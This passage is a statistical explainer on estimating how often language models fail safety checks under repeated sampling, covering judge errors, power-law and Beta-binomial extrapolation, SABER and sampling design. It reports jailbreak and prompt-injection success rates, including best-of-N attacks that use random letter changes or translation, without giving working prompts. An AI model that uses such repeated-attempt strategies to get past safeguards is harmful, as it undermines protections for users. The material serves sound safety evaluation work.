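At temperature 0, p(x) on a shared server can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the traffic. A tester with a private, idle machine may get the same safe answer every time, while customers at a busy hour sometimes get a different one. Samples drawn within the same minute may not be independent, because they may share the same server load, so it is safer to spread them over several days.

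### Failure rates at different temperatures

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, measured how often models fail when given the same prompts many times. The method is named after an engineering practice in which testers heat or shake electronic parts to make weaknesses appear sooner. Here the main stress is sampling temperature.

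In a first round, Google's small open model Gemma 3N E4B repeatedly answered a set of safety-related prompts. Its failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Prompts that fail every time also add to the rate, so failures at temperature 0 don't by themselves show that the model is inconsistent.

The main round used 90 other prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rate hardly changed with temperature for Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, it fell from about 8% to about 3% as the temperature rose.

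*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, a companion paper on the same four models, instead states that failure rates rise with temperature. It reports rates by temperature only for Gemma in the first round, where they do rise, and not for the comparison of the four models. The main study's flatter result is more convincing because that study used the same prompts and equal numbers of samples at each temperature, and calculated confidence intervals.

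The choice of prompts affected the failure rate more than the temperature did. At temperature 0, Gemma failed on 5.5% of samples in the first round and 19.5% in the second, a larger difference than the one between any two temperatures.

### Where the line for failure lies

GPT-OSS's unusual result may stem from how failure was defined. Broadwater used a language model judge to sort each output into categories such as safe, harmful, lacking a refusal, or gibberish. At temperature 0, 6.1% of GPT-OSS's outputs were gibberish, which accounts for most of its 7.8% failure rate. Greedy decoding is prone to repetitive loops, so a higher temperature may have produced less gibberish.

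Broadwater also calculated the failure rates at temperature 0 under three definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, no clear refusal or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse under every definition, but the ratio between the models ranges from 2.5 to 11.4. The "no clear refusal" category is broad. The judge's instructions count a response as a failure if it suggests a safe alternative to a harmful request without explicitly refusing. An operator worried about dangerous instructions should probably use the first row, while one whose customers complain about broken answers needs the third.

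On a conventional benchmark with three samples per prompt, the two models had almost equal scores, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS. Broadwater takes this as evidence that a few samples per prompt can hide failures. Using few samples can miss prompts that fail only occasionally, but it doesn't bias the estimated average failure rate downward. The benchmark gives half a point for an answer without a clear refusal. Scored that way, the category shares from 100 samples per prompt would give about 0.88 and 0.92, so the number of samples can hardly explain the high scores.

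### Judge errors over many attempts

Even with a fixed definition, a judge will sometimes apply it wrongly. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs, and its errors are independent. A query that never fails then has a 1% chance of a false flag on each sample, and the chance of at least one in 100 samples is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

A tester who sampled only perfectly safe queries would therefore report an at-least-once rate of 63%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that the rate would be 39.5% with 50 samples.

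In general, suppose the judge catches a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe outputs. The chance of a flag on one sample is then

t · p(x) + f · (1 − p(x)).

If p(x) is 0.1% for every query, t is 90% and f is 1%, the judge flags about 1.09% of outputs. That is eleven times the true rate, and more than 90% of the flags are false. A tester who knows t and f can recover the true rate by subtracting f from the flagged share and dividing the result by t − f. But when failures are rare, a small error in f makes the corrected rate unreliable. By the rule of three, showing that f is below 0.01% takes 30,000 safe outputs with no false flags.

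Missed failures distort the at-least-once rate less. If a query fails 5% of the time and the judge catches only half of these failures, the measured per-sample rate is half the true one. But over 100 samples, the chance of at least one flag is 92%, compared with 99.4% for a perfect judge.

With 10,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues' judge flagged at least one output for 74.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. False flags could inflate this figure but are unlikely to account for all of it. Wrongly flagging 0.013% of outputs would be enough to produce it, but the same judge flagged at least one output for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. If its errors were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about 0.002% of outputs, and false flags alone would give Llama at most 17.9% too. This argument fails if the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's style of answer than on Olmo's.

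Such differences between styles do occur. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared three judges:

- Keyword matching counts an answer as a success for the attacker if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score and counts anything above 0.5.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, gives zero for a refusal and otherwise rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

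One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translated the answers back. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of cases as successes, the classifier 62.7% and the language model 2.7%. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal phrase but doesn't help anyone. For the science-fiction attack, however, the classifier was the stricter of the two methods that read the whole answer. It counted no successes, while the language model counted 37.3%.

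The paper's estimate of about 42% for repeated requests comes from sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. All three judges found no successes with one answer per request, but the results were very different with 100.

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model (Qwen3-30B) | 50% |
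| Manual inspection | about 42% |

Some high-scoring answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. The manual figure is the most reliable one here, but it is an informal estimate based on one author's subjective criteria. It agreed well with the language model's verdicts. Still, because 42% is far above zero, judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect of asking repeatedly.

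### Checking the flagged outputs

The remedy that needs the least extra computation is to judge each flagged output again and count it as a failure only if the second verdict agrees. Few outputs need a second verdict because most are never flagged. If the errors are independent, a 1% false-flag rate falls to 0.01%, and the chance of a false failure in 100 samples falls from 63% to 1%. But a judge that catches 90% of real failures on one pass would catch only 81% of them on both.

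Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter version for attacks, called Consistency for Attack Success. An attack prompt counts as successful only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" in all k evaluations. In tests of four attack methods on five models, raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The evaluation set had only 10 prompts, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

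With the judge at temperature 0, the drop disappeared. The repeated evaluations therefore measured how often the judge's verdict changed on the same output. Measuring how often the attack would work again requires drawing new outputs from the model, as Monteuuis and colleagues do when they build their attack prompts.

Setting the judge's temperature to 1.0 instead of 0 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for the Crescendo attack when all ten verdicts had to be harmful. (The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as an increase in the rate for a single verdict, which contradicts its results section.) A drop is expected, because a borderline output that the judge flags half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of receiving ten harmful verdicts in a row. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of the outputs that this rule removes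 were harmless.

Repeating the verdict also does not correct systematic errors. A keyword matcher that misclassifies a translated request as a harmful answer will do so every time. A second judge of a different kind can catch such errors, but the two may use different definitions of failure. If an attack counted as successful only when both the classifier and the language model flagged the response, the science-fiction attack would have a success rate of zero.

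A person can settle many of these cases by reading the flagged outputs. At a 1% false-flag rate, 50 queries with 100 samples each produce about 50 false flags to read, while 313 requests with 10,000 samples each produce about 31,000. Because people disagree about borderline answers, at least two people should label the outputs separately, using written criteria and without knowing which model wrote which answer.

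Small audits of the judge don't replace this work. Broadwater checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts by hand. Even if all 100 were correct, the judge's error rate could be as high as 3%. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe outputs would flag 95% of perfectly safe queries at least once in 100 samples.

Reading only the flagged outputs also misses the failures that were not flagged. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged outputs are failures, someone would have to read a random sample of 3,000 of them and find no failures.

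## How the at-least-once rate grows with the number of attempts

A tester who draws 100 samples of each query can measure F(100) directly. If somebody might later send a query 10,000 times, the tester needs F(10,000), but drawing that many samples of every query is often too expensive. The tester can instead predict F(10,000) from the smaller test, which requires knowing how F(k) grows with k. F(k) grows very differently for a single query than for an average over many queries.

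### Exponential decline for one query, slower decline on average

For a single query with failure probability p, the chance of no failure in k attempts is

(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk),

which is an exponential decline. With p = 1%, the chance of no failure is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

Averages over many queries often decline much more slowly. Brown and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt mathematics and coding problems many times, and Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated harmful requests to commercial chatbots with random changes to the spelling and capital letters. If F(k) stands for the share of problems solved, or requests answered harmfully, at least once in k attempts, both groups found that

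−ln F(k) ≈ a · k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. When F(k) is close to one, −ln F(k) is almost the same as 1 − F(k), the average chance of no success in k attempts. That chance therefore falls as a power of k. With b = 0.3, for example, it halves every time the number of attempts grows tenfold.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how an average of exponential declines can be a power law. After k attempts, queries with p far above 1/k have almost certainly failed at least once, and queries with p far below 1/k almost certainly haven't. So 1 − F(k) is roughly the share of queries with p below 1/k. If the share of queries below any small p is proportional to p^b, then 1 − F(k) is roughly proportional to k^(−b). Each query still follows its own exponential curve, but the queries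 that haven't failed after many attempts are mostly those whose curves fall slowest.

The exact version uses the density f(p), which gives the share of queries per unit of p. Suppose that f(p) ≈ A · p^(b−1) near zero, for some constant A. When k is large, only small values of p contribute to the average, so

1 − F(k) ≈ ∫ A · p^(b−1) · e^(−kp) dp.

Substituting t = kp moves k outside the integral:

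1 − F(k) ≈ A · k^(−b) · ∫ t^(b−1) · e^(−t) dt = A · Γ(b) · k^(−b).

The last integral, from zero to infinity, defines the gamma function Γ(b), which extends factorials to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild regularity conditions, so the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density near zero behaves like p^(b−1).

If all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally common, the density is flat, b is 1, and 1 − F(k) is exactly 1/(k + 1). If b is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a large share of the queries fail very rarely. Queries with high failure rates do not affect b. Raising p from 25% to 75% for a group of queries changes μ substantially but has almost no effect on F(1,000).

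Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against recorded attempts by Pythia, a family of open language models, at 128 mathematics problems. They also used recorded attempts by attackers at 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, against models that included versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The curve for every problem and request fell exponentially, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The estimated success probabilities piled up near zero, as predicted. This pile-up is more informative than the exponential curves, because testers usually calculate a query's whole curve from its number of successes, using a formula that produces a nearly exponential curve whether or not the attempts were independent.

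The one exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, for which 1 − F(k) fell faster than any power law. The attackers had succeeded on every request within their sampling budget, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the decline. In theory, the same thing happens whenever p has a lower limit above zero. For example, if no query has p below 1%, then 1 − F(k) cannot exceed 0.99^k.

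This also limits how far a power law can extend in any finite test set. If all 159 requests can fail, the average falls exponentially too once k is well above 1/p for the request with the lowest p. A power law fitted to a benchmark describes a range of k, which may end beyond the number of attempts tested.

It is unclear how common the necessary distribution is outside benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers produce it by choosing problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to publish striking patterns such as power laws. Neither reason applies to ordinary users' queries, so an exponent b from a set of harmful requests shouldn't be applied to those queries.

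### When some queries never fail

A power law for 1 − F(k) implies that F(k) eventually reaches 100%. If a share π of the queries can never fail, F(k) levels off at 1 − π instead. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* suggests that hard refusals, safety filters or restricted decoding could have this effect, and extends its formula to

F(k) = (1 − π) · (1 − C · k^(−α)),

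where C and α describe the queries that can fail.

Queries with a nonzero failure probability p can still produce a plateau if p is far below 1/k. For example, Phi-4's estimated failure probability for one harmful request is 5 × 10^−12, which adds practically nothing to F(k) until k reaches the billions.

A flat curve may therefore start rising again. Suppose that half of all queries fail 10% of the time and the other half fail on average once in ten million samples. F(k) reaches 50.0% by 100 attempts and is only 50.05% at 10,000. At ten million attempts it is 82%. A tester who stopped at 10,000 could not distinguish this curve, within sampling error, from one in which the second half never fails.

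### The formula for a Beta distribution

To turn these ideas into a prediction, researchers usually assume that p follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with the density

f(p) = p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

The constant B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the total probability equal one. The parameter α determines the shape near zero, and β determines the shape near one. The average failure probability is μ = α/(α + β).

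The Beta distribution is convenient here because multiplying its density by (1 − p)^k only changes β to β + k in the exponent. The average chance of no failure is therefore the ratio of two B terms:

1 − F(k) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + k) / ( Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + k) ).

The same quantity can be written as a product of k fractions, which a spreadsheet can calculate:

1 − F(k) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × ⋯ × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

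Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt passes when all earlier ones have passed. The fractions rise toward 1 because a query that has passed many times is probably one of the safer queries.

For large k, Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k) is close to k^(−α), which gives

F(k) ≈ 1 − C · k^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

This is the power law again, with b = α. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* reports that the approximation is accurate to about one percentage point for k ≥ 20 if α < 1 and β < 2. For larger β, the paper recommends replacing k with k + β + (α − 1)/2.

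That correction can be essential when failures are rare. With α = 0.3 and β = 29.7, μ is 1%, and the uncorrected formula gives a 138% chance of no failure in ten attempts, while the corrected one gives the right value, 91.6%. The table compares this distribution with a model in which every query has p = 1%.

| Attempts k | Chance of no failure, every query at 1% | Chance of no failure, Beta(0.3, 29.7) |
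|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 34% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 17% |

After ten attempts, the two columns differ by about one percentage point, so a tester would need many queries to tell the models apart. After 1,000 attempts, one model has failed on almost every query, while the other has failed on two thirds of them.

### A worked example with prompt injection

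In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will process, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, with strong attacks of this kind. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

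If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of succeeding against every target, the rate would be 1 − 0.953^10 = 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rates are lower, and the gap is much larger at 100 attempts than at 10. We'd expect this if some targets are easier to attack than others.

A Beta distribution allows for such differences. It has two parameters, so two of the reported rates determine it and the third can serve as a check. The rate for one attempt fixes α/(α + β) at 4.7%. Setting F(100) to 63% then gives α ≈ 0.37 and β ≈ 7.4. The table compares this fit with three other models.

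| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | not reported |
| Same chance everywhere | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | practically 100% |
| Beta, fitted at 1 and 100 | 4.7% | 27.5% | 63% | 84% |
| Beta, fitted at 1 and 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 85% | 99% |
| 63% of targets fail 7.5% of the time, the rest never | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |

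Neither Beta distribution matches all three rates. The one fitted to the rates at 1 and 100 attempts is 6 percentage points too low at 10 attempts. The one fitted to the rates at 1 and 10 attempts is 22 points too high at 100. The second error is worse because a tester would want to use the distribution to predict the rate at many attempts from the rates at a few.

The crude model in the last row, which treats 37% of the targets as immune and the others as equally vulnerable, comes closest. It may still be wrong, because three numbers are too few to distinguish immune targets from very resistant ones. The difference matters at higher attempt counts, where two models that agree at 1 and 100 attempts, and differ by less than seven percentage points at 10, predict 63% and 84% at 1,000.

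Interpreting the rate also depends on what counted as one attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model says that Gray Swan took the attacks from a competition among thousands of experts and selected a subset that had worked against several models. It does not specify whether the 100 attempts repeated one attack or used different ones. If they repeated one, F(k) has its usual meaning. If each attempt used an attack drawn at random from the collection, the formulas still hold, with p as the chance that such an attack works on a given target. If the testers went through a fixed list, the attempts were not independent draws from one distribution, and the rate may have levelled off partly because the best attacks came early or because the list held too few that suited the remaining targets.

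Later models have much lower rates in a newer Gray Swan test, though the results are not directly comparable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for Claude Opus 5, and 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If every attempt on a given model had the same independent chance of success, the rates within 15 attempts would be about 3.0% for Opus 5 and 7.2% for Opus 4.8. Rounding can't explain the whole difference for either model. For Opus 5, even a single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

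### Estimates from the counts alone

A tester who has raw counts, not just published percentages, can estimate F(k) without assuming any distribution, as long as k is no larger than the number of samples per query. The standard method is the unbiased formula above, 1 − C(r − c, k)/C(r, k). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, with successful programs as the events.

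The formula averages over every possible choice of k samples from the r, so it requires r ≥ k.

Even when r is large enough, the estimate gets noisier as k approaches r. For a query with p = 1% and 100 samples, the estimate's standard deviation is one percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100, where the estimate can only be 0% or 100%. Averaging over many queries reduces this noise, but a test with few queries may still give a poor estimate when k is close to r.

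A tempting way round the requirement is to put the observed rate p̂ = c/r into the formula for k attempts:

1 − (1 − p̂)^k.

This "plug-in" estimate can be computed for any k, but it is too low on average. The estimated chance of no failure, (1 − p̂)^k, is convex in p̂, so by Jensen's inequality random errors in p̂ raise its average. The worst case is a query with no failures in the test, for which p̂ and the plug-in estimate are both zero, however large k is.

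Suppose every query has p = 0.1% and the tester draws 100 samples of each. The true F(1,000) is 63%. About 90% of the queries show no failures, so their estimated F(1,000) is 0%. Nearly all the others show one failure, which gives an estimate of almost 100%. The average estimate is 9.5%, less than a sixth of the true rate. Testing more queries wouldn't reduce this bias, because it depends on the number of samples per query.

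### Predicting more attempts than the test contains

Extrapolating beyond r requires an assumption about the shape of the curve or the distribution of p. The simplest method is to plot −ln F(k) against k on logarithmic scales for k up to r, fit a straight line, and extend it. The slope gives the exponent b.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, raise four objections to this regression:

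- The points on the plot come from the same samples. For a single query with some failures and some passes, the estimate at one k even determines the estimates at all the others. Ordinary regression treats the points as independent evidence.
- The estimates are noisier at some values of k than at others, and ordinary regression gives them equal weight.
- The data may not follow a power law at all.
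- If they do, the power law may only appear at values of k that the test doesn't reach.

To illustrate the last objection, suppose that 1 − F(k) = 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term is larger at first, but it shrinks faster, so the second eventually becomes larger. Extending a line through the values of 1 − F(k) at 1 and 10 attempts, on logarithmic scales, gives a prediction of 0.4% of queries without a failure after 1,000 attempts. The correct figure is 2.6%, about seven times as many.

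Kazdan and colleagues also report that the regression often predicted rates above 100%. If they ran the regression as they wrote it, those predictions came from their version, not the original method. They write −ln F(k) as a linear function of ln k, which makes F(k) a power of k that can exceed one. Brown and Hughes used F(k) = exp(−a · k^(−b)), which stays below one for every k. The other four objections from Kazdan and colleagues apply to both versions.

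Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating the distribution of p first, then calculating the curve from it. They sorted the queries into bins by observed success rate and chose the distribution that best matched the number in each bin. This method places the p of a query with no successes somewhere in the lowest bin, instead of setting it to 0. On artificial data with a known exponent, it reduced the relative error in b about tenfold compared with regression.

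But binning has its own bias. When Kazdan and colleagues applied the method to artificial queries with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, it put too much weight near zero. On real data, it consistently underestimated F(k) for large k.

Their alternative works with the counts directly. If p follows a Beta distribution, the chance of seeing c failures in r samples of a random query is

P(c) = C(r, c) · B(c + α, r − c + β) / B(α, β),

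where C(r, c) is again the number of ways to choose c things from r. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution. A computer searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and the Gamma-function formula above then gives F(k) for any k. No query needs its own estimate of p. A count of zero in 100 samples enters as evidence that p is probably small, with less weight than a count of zero in 1,000.

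Because the formula allows a different r for each query, some queries can get more samples than others. Kazdan and colleagues always take the next sample from a query with the fewest successes so far, choosing the one with the fewest attempts if several are tied. When the event is a failure, most samples go to the queries that haven't failed yet, which determine F(k) at large k.

They constructed an extreme case to show the benefit. Half of the problems had a 30% chance of success and half had none, so F(k) levels off at 50%. Evenly spread samples weren't enough to distinguish whether the second half was impossible or merely hard, and the fit predicted too high a rate. Concentrating samples on those problems corrected the overestimate much sooner. The benefit is small when most queries rarely produce the event, as with harmful answers from a well-trained model, because there are few easy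 queries to save samples on.

To test this on real data, they took mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests with 10,000 recorded attempts each, and used a small part of the attempts to predict F(k) for k up to 1,000. Their method came closest to the measured rates across the models and datasets. They acknowledge that, on these data, they couldn't easily separate the effect of adaptive sampling from that of the better fit.

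In one of their artificial tests, with an average of four samples for each of 64 queries, the beta-binomial prediction of F(1,000) had a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binning method. This result is more impressive but deserves less weight, because the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1. That is itself a Beta distribution (α = β = 1), so the method was fitting exactly the right model.

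### SABER and its tests

SABER, the method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, starts from the same beta-binomial fit. Its preferred version then uses only α from the fit and takes the starting level from the measured rate at r attempts:

F(k) ≈ 1 − (1 − F(r)) · (r/k)^α.

Because β cancels out, errors in estimating it do not directly affect the prediction, which starts from a measured value even if the Beta distribution fits badly.

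The test used 159 HarmBench requests, three attack methods, two target models and two judges, which makes twelve combinations. Each attempt included a newly generated attack prompt as well as a new answer, so p here belongs to a request and not to one exact wording. For every combination, the experimenters collected 10,000 attempts per request, drew 100 of these at random, and predicted F(1,000). SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the twelve results in its main table average 1.66.)

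The plug-in estimate was too low in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the twelfth, the attack succeeded on every request and both methods predicted 100%. The next table shows the results for one target, GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge.

| Attack method | Fitted α | Measured F(1,000) | Plug-in prediction | SABER prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack suffixes | 0.16 | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
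| Random changes to letters and capitals | 0.37 | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, a model that rewrites the request | 0.99 | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three cases, using 200 samples per request, it predicted that F(k) would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

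The SABER paper's formula implies that risk grows slowly with the number of attempts when α is small, although the paper says that a small α means rapid growth. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of requests without a success by 10^(−α), which is 0.69 for α = 0.16 and 0.10 for α = 0.99. If F(100) is 63%, reaching 95% takes about 27 million attempts with α = 0.16 and about 750 with α = 0.99. The experiments agree with the formula. ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than random text changes on a single attempt, but the text changes, which have a larger α, had the higher rate at 15 attempts.

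SABER's small average error comes from fairly favourable conditions. The predictions extend the test only tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000, and all twelve measured rates at 1,000 attempts are above 72%, so a large share of the requests had already produced successes in the first 100. The results don't show how well the method would work on a model that fails on only a few requests in the test. Nine of the twelve predictions were also too low, which is the unsafe direction. The largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the measured rate was 88.6%.

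### What a small test can reveal about rare failures

The accuracy of a beta-binomial prediction at large k depends on the density of p near zero, where a small test provides the least information. With 100 samples per query, the following three kinds of query look almost the same.

| Failure probability p | Chance of no failure in 100 samples | Chance of a failure in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
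| 0.1% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

If half the queries in a test show no failures, the counts alone give little information about how that half divides among the three rows. The fitted Beta distribution estimates the division by extrapolating from the density at larger p, where there are failures to count. The two fits to the Opus 4.5 rates show how this extrapolation can go wrong. Fitting the rates at 1 and 10 attempts gave α ≈ 1.15, while fitting the rates at 1 and 100 attempts gave α ≈ 0.37.

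A goodness-of-fit test can detect some cases where a Beta distribution fits poorly. The SABER paper tested whether Beta distributions could plausibly have produced its counts. Nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The paper describes the other three as borderline or as having unusually many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%. SABER's predictions were still within 2.3 points for the two that failed, and its largest error was for the marginal one.

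A pass only shows that the counts don't clearly contradict the Beta distribution. Two distributions that differ only at values of p far below 1/r produce nearly the same counts, so no test on those counts can tell them apart. For a stricter check, a tester with 1,000 samples per query can fit the model to 100 of them and compare its prediction of F(1,000) with the measured rate, though this doesn't test predictions for 10,000 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their 10,000 attempts per problem can't resolve probabilities below about 0.01%, and that large AI developers need predictions for values of k several orders of magnitude higher.

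Some limits on F(k) hold for any distribution of p. More attempts can't lower the at-least-once rate, so F(k) is at least F(r). And since (1 − p)^k is (1 − p)^r raised to the power k/r, Jensen's inequality gives an upper limit. For k ≥ r,

F(r) ≤ F(k) ≤ 1 − (1 − F(r))^(k/r).

The lower limit applies if the queries that haven't failed yet never will, and the upper limit applies if all queries have the same p. For Opus 4.5, a rate of 63% at 100 attempts is consistent with anything from 63% to 99.995% at 1,000. Olmo-3-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of requests in 10,000 samples, so its rate at 100,000 could be anywhere from 17.9% to 86%, before allowing for sampling error. A prediction within such a range depends on an assumption about the queries that haven't failed yet, so a tester who publishes one should also report the range and the assumed distribution of p.

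## Two-level sampling: how many queries, how many samples of each

A tester who can collect 100,000 outputs could send 100,000 different queries once each, or 1,000 queries 100 times each. The second test gives a better estimate of each query's failure rate, which is needed to predict F(k) for large k. But it estimates the per-sample rate μ much less precisely, because samples of the same query tend to have the same outcome.

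Statisticians call the second plan a two-level design. The tester draws m queries at random, then r samples for each. The best m and r depend on how much the failure probability p(x) differs between queries, the resources a new query requires, and which failure rate the tester wants to know.

### Two sources of random error

If c of the r samples of a query are failures, the observed failure rate of that query is p̂ = c/r. The estimate of μ is the average of p̂ over the m queries. It can be wrong because the tester happened to draw unusual queries or the model happened to produce unusual outputs for them.

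For one fixed query with failure probability p, the observed rate p̂ has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/r. For a randomly drawn query, the law of total variance adds the variance of that mean to the average of that variance:

Var(p̂) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/r

The tester draws the m queries independently, so averaging over them divides the variance by m:

Var(μ̂) = ( Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/r ) / m

Extra samples of the same queries reduce only the second term, while extra queries reduce both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(p) is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6. Compared with one sample per query, two samples lower the variance by a third and six lower it by five ninths, but no number of samples can lower it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of queries, with one sample each, would halve the variance.

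### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

A single output is either a failure (1) or not (0), so its variance is μ(1 − μ). This is also the sum of the two parts above, Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share that comes from differences between queries:

ρ = Var(p) / ( μ(1 − μ) )

In chatbot A, every query fails 0.1% of the time, so ρ is 0. In chatbot B, one query in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do, so ρ is 1. If p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

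There is a more intuitive way to read ρ. If one sample of a query has failed, the chance that the next sample of that query also fails is E[p²]/μ, which equals μ + ρ(1 − μ). When μ is far smaller than ρ, this is nearly ρ itself. A tester can therefore estimate ρ cheaply by sending each failed query once more. If 10,000 different queries produce 20 failures, and 6 of those 20 queries fail again, ρ is roughly 0.3. (With so few failures, the 95% interval for the chance of failing again runs from about 12% to 54%.)

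Putting ρ into the variance formula gives

Var(μ̂) = μ(1 − μ)/(m·r) × (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance that m·r independent tests would have. The second, the design effect, is how many times larger repeated samples make that variance. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally precise. For 1,000 queries and ρ = 0.3, the results are as follows.

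| Samples per query | Total outputs | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | about 2,700 |
| 100 | 100,000 | about 3,260 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 3,330 |

The number cannot exceed m/ρ, which is 3,333 here. Nearly all of the last 900,000 outputs are wasted if the tester only wants to know μ.

A ρ of 0.3 is at the low end of what researchers have measured on benchmarks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran several models 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. GAIA tests an AI agent's reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES tests its ability to combine facts from several documents. On the full GAIA set, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. These models failed in 23% to 93% of attempts, so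 the values may not apply to failures that happen once in 10,000 samples.

A tester with few samples per query can easily overestimate ρ. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimate for GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions fell from 0.65 with two runs per question to 0.56 with 64. Most of this drop comes from their formula, although they describe it as regression to the mean. They use the variance of the observed question averages as Var(p), but that variance also includes E[p(1 − p)]/r. If the true ρ is about 0.56, the uncorrected formula should give about 0.64 at two runs, close to their 0.65. Subtracting E[p(1 − p)]/r from the variance removes the bias.

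They also propose ρ as a measure of reliability, with values below 0.50 counting as poor. A low ρ can be misleading when failures are rare. Chatbot A answers correctly 99.9% of the time on every query, yet its ρ is zero because no query is harder than another. They acknowledge that a low value may only mean the tasks differ little in difficulty.

The same limit applies to a judge that labels one output several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from language models used as judges. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For one highly correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number only from 1.116 to 1.123. Repeating a verdict therefore removes much less judge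 error than it would if the errors were independent.

### Standard errors for repeated queries

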